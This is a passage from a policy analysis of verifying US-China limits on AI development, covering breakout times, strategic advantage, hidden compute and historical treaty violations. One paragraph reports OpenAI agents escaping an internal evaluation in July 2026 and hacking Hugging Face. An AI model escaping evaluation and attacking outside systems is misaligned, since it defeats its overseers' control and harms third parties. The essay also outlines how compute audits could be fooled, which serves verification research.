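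Davidson and colleagues also find a "rapid" scenario fairly plausible. In this scenario, software improvements are worth at least a millionfold increase in compute within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in designing and making chips. The leader then goes straight from software gains to hardware gains, so the rival has no slow period in which to catch up. Nobody can tell in advance which scenario a breakout would follow.

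### Decisive strategic advantage

A lead in AI, even one of five years, gives a state power over its rival only once the state can use it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is an advantage in technology and other areas large enough for "complete world domination". For an agreement, a smaller lead would count as decisive, because a state could lose the ability to protect its vital interests long before another could rule the world.

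Advocates of an AI race usually avoid Bostrom's term, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons.

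The nuclear comparison weakens his case. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. Participants in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, disagreed about whether it could have done so. One thought that dropping a few bombs on Soviet cities, then more as factories made them, could have given the United States world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942.

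Kokotajlo finds better support in the history of weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete. He concludes that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months. In 2019 he put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff at 30 percent or more. His later correction weakened the case that a project could keep a lead that long, but he still thought such a lead would probably be enough.

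That conclusion assumes everything speeds up together. In the nineteenth century, ship designs and shipyards improved side by side. In a software intelligence explosion, new designs might arrive ten times as fast while shipyards worked at almost their old speed, so a state could be five years ahead in research and have the same navy as before.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in Grace's reading group that a small project would need an enormous gain in productivity to matter. A team with a billion-dollar budget would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output even if it became 10,000 times as productive. He saw a danger mainly if the change was rapid and surprised other people. His objection applies more to companies than to superpowers. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share, would need only to triple it to match everyone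 else combined, if their output stayed the same. Christiano has since agreed, in a comment that Kokotajlo's review reproduces, that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

### Attacks that need little new hardware

The leader can use a new weapon only until its rival has an adequate defence. Suppose the leader needs 18 months to build and deploy the weapon, while the rival makes the same discovery six months later and needs 12 months to deploy a defence. Both are ready in month 18, so the leader never has an advantage it can use. If the leader could deploy the weapon in six months, it would have a year of superiority. A short lead is therefore most useful for attacks that need little hardware, because they can be deployed quickly.

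Cyberattacks fit this description best. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale suggests judging each route to such an advantage by the materials it needs, the time it takes and the possible countermeasures. He points out that a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, while a cyberweapon needs only a computer. A state with much better AI could find flaws in its rival's networks and exploit them within days.

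It is less clear what the leading state could achieve with cyberattacks. It might damage the rival's AI projects and so lengthen its lead, which Delaney considers one way an early advantage could grow. Disabling the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces would be far more dangerous, but states can keep those networks physically separate from the internet. The attacker also can't test its malware on the real target, and would discover any mistake only after attacking a nuclear power.

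Better planning would also need little new equipment. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes operations that look attractive for the first few moves but turn out badly later. A state whose AI could plan beyond those first moves could set such traps, and an opponent with weaker planning would keep falling into them. This could win battles in a war that had already started, but a state at peace would have more chances to avoid the traps by refusing to act.

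### Faster weapons research

Pruet and colleagues use submarine detection to show how quickly military science might change. In their thought experiment, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, so the following decade brings a century's worth of advances. American planners would then have to defend submarines against technology they had not expected during the boats' working lives.

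In that world, a six-month lead would equal five years of sensing research. The leader would still have to make the sensors, place them across an ocean and learn to trust the results, and its rival would have the same knowledge six months later. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, argued that AI's military impact depends more on how well armed forces absorb it than on the technology.

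Even the tenfold increase is a guess. Pruet and colleagues found hardly any systematic measurements of how much AI speeds up science, and the experts they cite disagree widely. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, a tenfold increase. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two sceptics of fast AI progress, warn that AI could slow science down if its accurate predictions encouraged researchers to keep using wrong theories.

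### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear weapons make the second step much harder. As long as a state can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike of its own, an attempt to conquer it would be suicidal. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed whether AI could remove that ability. Lalwani listed three ways an attacker could do it: destroy all the weapons, cut off the orders to fire them, or build defences that stop the missiles in flight.

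Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. Radar hardly works through seawater, and submarines are so quiet that they are difficult to hear over the noise of the ocean. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors, but somebody would first have to build and place many of them. Pruet and colleagues mention that better superconductors might make sensitive magnetic detectors practical. AI is beginning to help researchers look for such superconductors, but they have not confirmed a breakthrough.

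Mobile missiles on land are more exposed. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could search them for launchers without any new hardware. China might not notice the improvement. But it could adopt cheap countermeasures, such as nets over roads, dummy launchers and faster vehicles, without matching American AI.

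The attacker would also have to find nearly everything at once. If a hypothetical arsenal had 300 weapons in separate places, and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of destroying them all. On average, three would survive. For a 90 percent chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.96 percent for each, and it would have to trust that figure without a rehearsal. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would stake the country's survival on an AI system's assurance that it had found every weapon.

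Pimpale (2026) takes the danger more seriously, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could undermine deterrence. Winter-Levy accepts that a fast takeoff could create dangerous periods if AI improved faster than states adapted their forces, but he expects some obstacles to remain because physics would not change and armed forces would need time to test new methods and revise their plans. The case that a country could become able to carry out a disarming strike within a few months looks weak. It is somewhat stronger for American attacks on Chinese mobile launchers than for Chinese attacks on American submarines, so the two countries may face different breakout times here as well.

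A nuclear arsenal protects some interests better than others. Winter-Levy gives the example of Russia, which can still resist American pressure over matters it considers vital even though its economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's. A nuclear threat is credible when a state's territory or government is at stake, but much less credible over a lost export market. A nuclear-armed state could therefore keep its independence and still lose most of its influence.

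### Outgrowing the rival

A leader could also win without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explores whether the country ahead in AI might come to produce more than all the others combined. If two economies both double every year and one is six months ahead, it stays 41 percent larger. But AI and robots might make growth speed up as an economy gets bigger, and then the economy that is six months ahead would become larger by a growing percentage.

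Suppose, for illustration, that an economy's output is inversely proportional to the time it has left before a certain date, and that the follower is six months behind the leader. When the leader has 12 months left, it produces 1.5 times as much as the follower. When it has one month left, it produces seven times as much. No real economy could follow this formula to the end, because output would become infinite. Forethought concludes that the leader could eventually account for more than 99 percent of world output, but only if it tried hard to do so.

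This route is slow at first. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate that making as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year, and new chip factories take several years. Other states could see the construction and respond, for example with an embargo, while they were still comparatively strong. The commenter who expected leaks to fall thought that even a small country could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade, and described the head start it would need as "Years definitely, months maybe".

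Outgrowing a rival also requires different strengths from winning at software. According to Davidson and colleagues, the outcome of a software explosion would depend entirely on who already owned the chips and algorithms, so power could end up with one country or even one company. If progress also needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence, because their companies are essential to the supply chain. If it also needed many more factories, power would spread further, to the Gulf states and China, which can expand their industry quickly and have fewer regulatory obstacles.

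An American lead in software might end before it produced an industrial lead. If software progress slowed after a few months, China could catch up in AI and then build robots and factories faster than the United States. But if software kept improving and quickly removed the delays in manufacturing, China's industrial advantage might come too late to matter.

### Three meanings of irreversible

People who call a lead irreversible may mean that the other state has been overtaken at the frontier, that it will lose the race to a final milestone such as superintelligence, or that it can no longer defend itself. Each meaning gives a very different breakout time.

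The table assumes that both countries start level and that only the violator advances. A new model takes three months to train. Reaching the final milestone requires ten years' worth of progress at the old pace, and an attack that the rival can't withstand requires five. If the attack also needs hardware, building it takes another 18 months. The training time is typical of recent models, but the other figures are made up for illustration.

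| Meaning | Breakout time at 3 times the old pace | Breakout time at 10 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaken at the frontier | 3 months | 3 months |
| Beaten to the final milestone | 40 months | 12 months |
| Unable to defend itself, software attack | 20 months | 6 months |
| Unable to defend itself, attack with new hardware | 38 months | 24 months |

A state that regards being overtaken as irreversible can hardly accept any agreement, because the breakout time is then so short that even immediate detection could come too late. But being overtaken does little permanent harm as long as the state can still copy the leader or wait for it to slow down.

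Losing the race to a milestone is harder to undo. A rival with equal resources that resumes a month late will arrive a month late, unless it copies or slows the violator's work. A rival with enough chips to progress twice as fast could still win if it resumed within 20 months of the breakout at the lower pace, or within 6 months at the higher one. However, Delaney points out that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not automatically make the United States supreme. The size of the gap matters more than the date, and arriving first is decisive only if the winner can use its advantage to gain the power to harm or coerce its rival before the rival catches up.

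The third meaning comes closest to what a security agreement has to prevent. In this example, an attack that needs hardware would still take 18 months to prepare even if research were infinitely fast, unless AI also sped up the factories. A software attack has no such minimum, so the shortest possible breakout time depends heavily on what cyberattacks could do to military command networks, which is uncertain.

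Governments may act before they know which meaning is right. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state has more reason to attack early if it expects an abrupt and decisive disadvantage than if it believes it still has time to respond. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence, by which he means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. A Chinese government with that expectation would probably measure its warning time up to the milestone, even if American forces needed years longer to threaten China's nuclear arsenal.

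## How could a state break out, and how soon would its rival notice?

The warning a government gets depends on how its rival cheats. A state that leaves an agreement openly can use almost all its chips, but the other side knows at once. A secret programme might stay hidden for years, but it would have only a small fraction of the compute.

| Route | Compute available | What would give it away | Likely detection delay |
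|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving openly | Nearly all the state's chips | The announcement, or the loss of monitoring | Hours to days |
| Misusing declared sites | Whatever the audits miss | Work logs, network traffic, power use | Weeks to months |
| Running a hidden site | Chips that nobody traced | Missing chips, power use, informants | Months to years |
| Finding a much more efficient algorithm | A few servers at first | Changes in what researchers do, or a surprisingly good model | Unknown, perhaps too long to help |

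The delays are rough judgements. No state has yet monitored another's AI development under an agreement, so nobody has measured them.

Most proposals for monitoring start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. Inspectors would have to check that known chips are being used as their owners declare and that no large stock of chips is undeclared. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics, which is sensible when the inspected state may be trying to cheat.

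### Leaving openly

North Korea ordered the IAEA's inspectors out in late December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty two weeks later. Other states didn't need intelligence to detect either move. If a state expelled inspectors from its data centres, its rival would know just as quickly. The main delay would come from the state claiming a technical fault, because a deliberate disconnection looks much the same as a failed sensor or a broken cable for the first day or two.

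An open breakout is dangerous because of its size. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a US national project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power. In 100 days, the project could perform roughly 3 × 10^29 calculations. A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need almost 15 years to perform as many.

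China could assemble much less computing power. A separate estimate by Epoch AI implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An open breakout by the United States would therefore leave less time to respond than one by China, unless China's share of the world's chips grows.

The agreement itself affects how much compute is available for an open breakout. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, AI keeps improving slowly at monitored sites, mainly through more compute, while the two governments hold back progress in algorithms. *AI 2040* prefers progress through compute because a hidden project can copy algorithms but not chips.

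Tom Davidson, who built several of the takeoff models, objects that Plan A builds up "dry tinder". Companies would own huge numbers of chips that the agreement barred from the most dangerous research, and they could quickly switch those chips to that research if the agreement collapsed. Limiting the number of chips would reduce this danger, but would leave a small hidden project with a larger share of the world's compute.

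Even using all its chips, a violator would need about three months to train a new model. It could save some time by planning its research before it left the agreement. This planning might need only a few people and little compute, so the rival could easily miss it.

### Misusing declared sites

A *declared site* is a data centre that a state has reported under the agreement and opened to monitoring. Instead of expelling the inspectors, the state could disguise forbidden research there as permitted work. It would have plenty of chips if it could fool the audits.

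*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such audits might work. The proposal is for companies that agree to spend less of their compute on making AI more capable, but a treaty inspector would face much the same task. The company logs every job its chips run, including who started it, when, on which chips and with what code or data. It then sorts the jobs into research that makes AI more capable and everything else, such as serving customers, safety research and screening for misuse. Every two weeks or so, it publishes each group's share of compute and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor checks the results.

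An inspector who measures only power use and network traffic may be unable to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Companies now do much of their training by letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, and those attempts involve the same kind of computation as answering customers. The answers to customers can also become training data.

Dean and Larsen list seven ways to defeat their basic scheme and conclude that it isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all the compute, the error in a fleet of 10 million H100-equivalents would be 600,000, more than the 500,000 that Plan A gives its hidden project. In one of their examples, a company that agrees to slow down spends 20 percent of its compute on capability research. If it could spend another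 6 percentage points undetected, it could do 30 percent more of that research than it had agreed to.

Fortnightly reports also set a minimum delay before detection. Forbidden work that starts at a random moment runs for a week, on average, before the reporting period ends. The auditor then has to find the discrepancy, rule out an honest mistake and convince a government.

Even a company with full access to its own records can be slow to find out what its systems have done. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to the technical report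 it published in August. The agents had left plenty of evidence, including more than 70,000 messages and files that METR's investigation found they had exchanged.

An inspector looking for a treaty violation might have noticed sooner than OpenAI, which wasn't looking for one. But the inspector would probably have had less access, and the operator might have tried to mislead them. Records are useful only if somebody examines them promptly and knows what to look for.

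Equipment for independently checking declared work is at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot system, which taps the network between chips and recomputes declared work to check whether the results match. The pilot covers a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A national system would have to cover millions of chips of several designs in a suspicious rival's buildings.

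### Running a hidden site

A hidden site needs chips that the other government has lost track of. Inspectors could start by comparing the chips they find at declared sites with the production and sales records of the few companies that dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips use.

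Future production is easier to monitor than past sales. Inspectors could put cameras in the factories, count components at each stage and make sure that workers destroy the defective ones. They would have to do this in China too. According to Transformer, Huawei expects to be able to make 750,000 AI chips in 2026. If inspectors missed 2 percent of them, they would miss 15,000 chips in a year, close to the 16,000 that Huawei could offer the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

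The United States has been tracing chips for several years to enforce its restrictions on exports to China, with discouraging results. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median estimate. Analysts can therefore be fairly sure that many chips are missing, but they do not know how many or where they are.

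Undeclared chips could be easier to find under an agreement than under export controls, which China doesn't help to enforce. American inspectors could visit Chinese factories and data centres, and an undeclared chip would itself be a violation. But smugglers have mostly served commercial buyers, and a government hiding a military project could be more careful.

Advance notice of new rules can also help those who want to evade them. *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank IFP, reports that plans to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the rules took effect in December 2024. Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. It also used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips. American officials learned of this only afterwards. Negotiations over an AI agreement would probably last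 longer than six months, so a state that wanted secret chips could acquire them before anyone had a right to inspect.

#### Satellites and power

Large data centres are hard to hide from anyone looking for them. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the biggest systems contain more than 100,000 chips and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. Satellite images can show the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and infrared images can show the heat.

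Smaller systems get much less attention. The same work used public information to compile a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, each with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time it began operating. The dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of such systems. Intelligence agencies could find more than researchers who rely on public sources, but they would also have to check thousands of ordinary data centres and factories.

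Newer chips make a hidden project harder to detect because they need less power for the same amount of compute. With original H100s, 500,000 H100-equivalents might need about 700 megawatts, including cooling. With the more efficient chips in Epoch AI's estimate for a national project, the same compute would need about 140 megawatts. That is still a lot for one building, but it would be less conspicuous if the state divided the chips between several sites.

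A satellite image also can't show what a data centre is for. *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Bloomberg's journalists found plans for 39 AI data centres in western China, with more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in total. The journalists identified the chips from permit documents in which the builders had named them. A secret state project would not file such documents, or would describe the building as something else.

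#### Intelligence and informants

Past weapons programmes suggest that a determined state can keep a secret for years. American officials said in 2008 that Syria had begun building a nuclear reactor in 2001, and that they had obtained convincing photographs of it only in 2007. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Western governments learned how large the programme was when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

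In the Soviet case, satellites had photographed some of the buildings for years, but the images did not show what happened inside them. A person who has worked on a project can explain its purpose, and a government often needs that explanation before it believes a finding. This is the argument for protecting whistleblowers and letting inspectors interview staff in private. But governments can't control when someone defects, so this evidence may arrive within a month or after 15 years.

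Experts can also give a project away by disappearing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he correctly concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. Leading AI researchers are few enough for a rival to track many of them. But if AI systems did most of the research, a secret project might need only a handful of people and would have fewer potential informants.

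### What Plan A assumes about secret projects

Plan A estimates how much compute a state could hide. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text but is not listed as an author, summarises the result in *Introducing Plan A* (2026): the two governments are expected to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead investigators to others. The governments would then move nearly all the chips to licensed sites that both could audit.

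The plan's supplement on covert projects assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently and that China runs a competent effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal. Under these assumptions, it gives an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent for the share of the world's AI compute that China could obtain without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

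In Plan A, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The branch of the scenario in which China cheats assumes about 500,000, or 0.25 percent. Alexander's untraced 1.5 percent would be 3 million, six times as many. Participants in an online discussion of the plan cited a median of 1.5 million, but that figure does not account for the chance that the United States finds the covert project.

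"Unambiguous evidence" is also a high standard. The United States might know that some chips were missing, or be watching a strange building, and still not count as having detected the project. The estimate therefore depends partly on how much doubt a government will tolerate.

Alexander reports that a project with the untraced chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A reader calculated that the secret Chinese project in one branch of the scenario would produce superintelligence in about 2044. The pause begins in 2030, when companies would otherwise have been about a year from superintelligence, so the reader asked why the secret project would need more than ten years to do that year's work.

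The paper's answer is that the project has so little compute. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would normally be used for AI research, which is 200 times as many as the project has. It is less clear how much this would slow the project. The table applies three simple rules, all much cruder than the paper's model. The last column compares the project with a single leading company that has a quarter of the research chips.

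| How research speed depends on compute | Years to do one year's work of the whole industry | Years to do one year's work of a leading company |
|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 200 | 50 |
| With the square root | 14 | 7 |
| Each tenfold cut makes research 40 percent slower | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The square-root rule roughly matches the scenario's date. The last rule extends the guess of the researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* to much larger cuts in compute. If it held, the hidden project would need only two or three years. The rule probably wouldn't hold, because a project that relied on AIs to do its research would have fewer of them with fewer chips, and it might be unable to train the largest models. Still, the "more than a decade" estimate comes from a model with a very uncertain input, so an agreement shouldn't depend on it.

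The authors remain substantially uncertain about covert projects, and members of the team had different intuitions about them. They believe other states would very likely discover a project of this size even without new technology. They are more confident about detection by 2040, when they hope reliable lie detectors and ways of inspecting AI work without exposing its secrets will have removed the doubt.

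The scenario's agreement begins about a year before AI could replace a company's coding staff. The authors say covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began well into a takeoff, because a hidden site would start with AI that could already do much of the research. Alexander adds that the technology for monitoring the licensed sites would take one or two years to prepare. To start in time, governments would have to pay for it before they had agreed on anything.

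### MIRI's answer, and the problem of a frozen frontier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a stricter agreement. Where Plan A lets AI advance slowly, MIRI's draft would stop frontier development until it could continue safely. A common objection is that China or another member would sign the agreement and continue development in secret.

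MIRI replies that verification would make a large secret project hard to run, and that frightened governments would punish one severely, if necessary by destroying its data centres. Verification would rely on the same kinds of evidence as in Plan A: supplier records, satellite images, power data, inspections and whistleblowers. A MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, though he says nobody knows. He hopes this would be too few to matter, and he expects the number to fall because chips break and a secret project would struggle to replace them.

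MIRI also argues that governments would accept much more intrusive inspections if they believed that superintelligence could kill everyone, and that they would spend billions on better methods or demand wider access if the first methods left too much doubt. This is plausible for leaders who hold that belief, but it depends on political will that current talks lack. It also gives little reason to expect the same from a government that thinks superintelligence is dangerous only in the other side's hands.

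The guess of at most 500,000 is close to the figure for Plan A's hidden project, but the same project is a greater threat under MIRI's agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that the hidden project starts level with the permitted frontier and advances at a tenth of companies' pace before the agreement. If the permitted frontier moves at half the old pace, then after ten years it has made five years' worth of progress and the hidden project has made one, so the hidden project never leads. If the frontier is frozen, the hidden project takes the lead almost at once and is a year's worth of progress ahead after ten years.

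One of Plan A's authors made a similar point about a version of the pause in which governments dismantle the chip industry. He wrote that a secret project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring more under such a pause. By 2040, the project could have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. He didn't think the outcome was obvious.

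DeepSeek's needs show roughly what a hidden stock of chips could do. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model. Even if each 950 matched an H100, MIRI's upper figure of 500,000 would be two and a half times as many. A hidden project of that size could probably train a model at the 2026 frontier and then more advanced ones. A project at MIRI's lower figure of 10,000 would first need much better algorithms.

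Chip failures would slow the project but not necessarily stop it. MIRI knows of no good estimate of how fast AI chips fail. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about a third would be left after ten years, and algorithms three times as efficient would make up for the loss.

MIRI's best reply is that a slow project has to stay secret for years, during which it needs a steady supply of power and spare parts and its staff have many opportunities to talk. The yearly chance of discovery needed to deter a government has to be calculated separately. MIRI's argument is much stronger if covert projects need a decade rather than two or three years, and the evidence on compute and research speed doesn't settle how long they would take.

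### Finding a much more efficient algorithm

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violator has to hide. If a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents found a way to train models ten times as efficiently, it could do work that used to take 5 million. The discovery might also let a state do forbidden work on chips the agreement doesn't monitor because they seem too few to matter.

Researchers can often make such discoveries with little compute. MIRI cites early research that found about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s to develop and test. About two-thirds also used fewer than 10^22 calculations for their experiments, which 16 H100s could perform in about 18 days at typical efficiency. No satellite could detect a computer that small, so controls on chips alone would have blocked only about a third of this work.

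Many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale before relying on them. MIRI's draft agreement would use these large tests to catch violators. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^22 calculations would have to report the run and its code, and inspectors would check that the code used only approved methods. An unknown method would be evidence of forbidden research. This could work at declared sites, but a state with hidden chips could run its large tests on those chips instead.

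People disagree about how much a small group could discover. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the decisive new approach to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. He thinks tens of thousands of organisations and people might then be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. One defender of Plan A replies that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. This claim is compatible with MIRI's figures, because a method found on a small computer may yield most of its benefit on a large one.

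The human brain shows that algorithms could in principle become far more efficient. A common but very uncertain estimate is that the brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. If an algorithm used chips as efficiently as the brain uses its cells, 500,000 H100s could run hundreds of thousands of human-level minds. Nobody knows how to write such an algorithm or how long finding one would take. *Introducing Plan A* warns that verification would fail once someone could train a dangerous system on the sort of computer a university owns, because anybody could hide a few machines.

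With so little hardware to look for, inspectors would have to watch the researchers. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and thinks a few hundred matter most. One of its researchers guesses that if the best 500 stopped frontier work, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. Governments could post auditors inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The auditors would see whether companies that had promised to only build products were still doing research.

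That approach depends on people doing the research. MIRI assumed that AI systems were not yet driving progress and conceded that verification would be harder once they were. Surveys of AI companies in 2026 already suggested that AI was helping substantially with coding. As AI takes over more of the work, inspectors would have to look for forbidden research in the records of what AI systems do, and they would again face the problem of sorting jobs at declared sites.

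Plan A would make all AI research public, so that other countries could see a dangerous line of work and object to it. This would also make inspection easier, because any private research would be suspicious. But Plan A accepts that a new approach would then reach every hidden project as soon as it was published, and that no government could undo this. A ban on sharing such research would keep more from the hidden projects, but it would make legitimate laboratories harder to tell from illegitimate ones.

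A rival might learn of a secret algorithm only from its results, which could be confusing evidence. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026, American officials could see that it was good but not exactly why. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. Officials also accused Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models. Transformer pointed out that nobody knew how much of the model's ability came from such copying and how much from its developers' ingenuity. Moonshot had also released its model publicly, which a government with a decisive secret would have no reason to do.

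MIRI discusses a way for governments to estimate how far a secret AI project could have progressed. An international authority could run its own closely supervised project with as many chips as the secret one might have. This would not show whether a secret project existed. MIRI's researcher has mixed feelings about the idea because the authority would be building some of the dangerous technology that the agreement was meant to prevent.

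## How long would a government take to respond?

A government that notices something odd has to confirm that it is a breach, decide what to do, and then make the response take effect. American officials made a similar division when they negotiated START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a 1989 assessment that separated collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Confirming the breach is also the last part of the detection delay, so a calculation that adds the detection and response delays should count it only once.

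### Three slow cases

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union build early-warning radars only at the edges of their territory, facing outwards. A large radar further inland could have directed a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 an American satellite spotted one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, after several years of construction. Cloud and the long Arctic night had helped hide it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

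Analysts quickly saw the problem with the radar. A press article in the CIA's public archive mentions a secret warning from the Defense Intelligence Agency dated 15 July 1983. The US government took six more months to make a public accusation, while officials reviewed the evidence and questioned the Soviet Union through diplomatic channels. On 23 January 1984, President Reagan sent Congress a report that called the radar "almost certainly" a violation (Reagan Library, 1984). His next report dropped the words "almost certainly" (Reagan Library, 1985).

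Washington then couldn't decide what to do. In 1985 Pentagon officials wanted "offsetting violations", the arms control agency wanted Moscow to settle old charges before any new treaty, and the State Department wanted clearer treaty language. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the Pentagon was still studying possible responses in 1988. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed even declaring a "material breach", the legal step towards ending the treaty. They argued that the United States had no banned project it wanted to start, while the Soviet Union could build a national missile defence fairly quickly if the treaty ended.

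Moscow also had reasons to stall. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union stopped construction in 1987 but offered to dismantle the radar in exchange for a promise by both sides not to leave the treaty for an agreed period, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Moscow agreed to dismantle it in September 1989 and admitted the violation a month later. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze said that Soviet leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth about the station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

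Russia's 9M729 missile was harder to recognise as a breach. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, but it allowed tests at those ranges from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia probably began developing the 9M729 in secret by the mid-2000s and started testing it late in that decade, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)*. Russia tested the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and to shorter distances from a mobile one, according to remarks by Coats quoted in The Diplomat (2018). Each test could pass as legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a banned missile. A state could split forbidden AI research into innocent-looking jobs in the same way.

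American officials raised the missile with Russia starting in 2013, and Russia denied any violation. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in November 2016 without progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate* (2019). Washington made its accusation public in 2014 but did not formally leave the treaty until 2 August 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. By late 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile. Leaving the treaty also did not give the United States missiles of its own, and the US Army first sent a new launcher for missiles in this range abroad in April 2024, nearly five years later.

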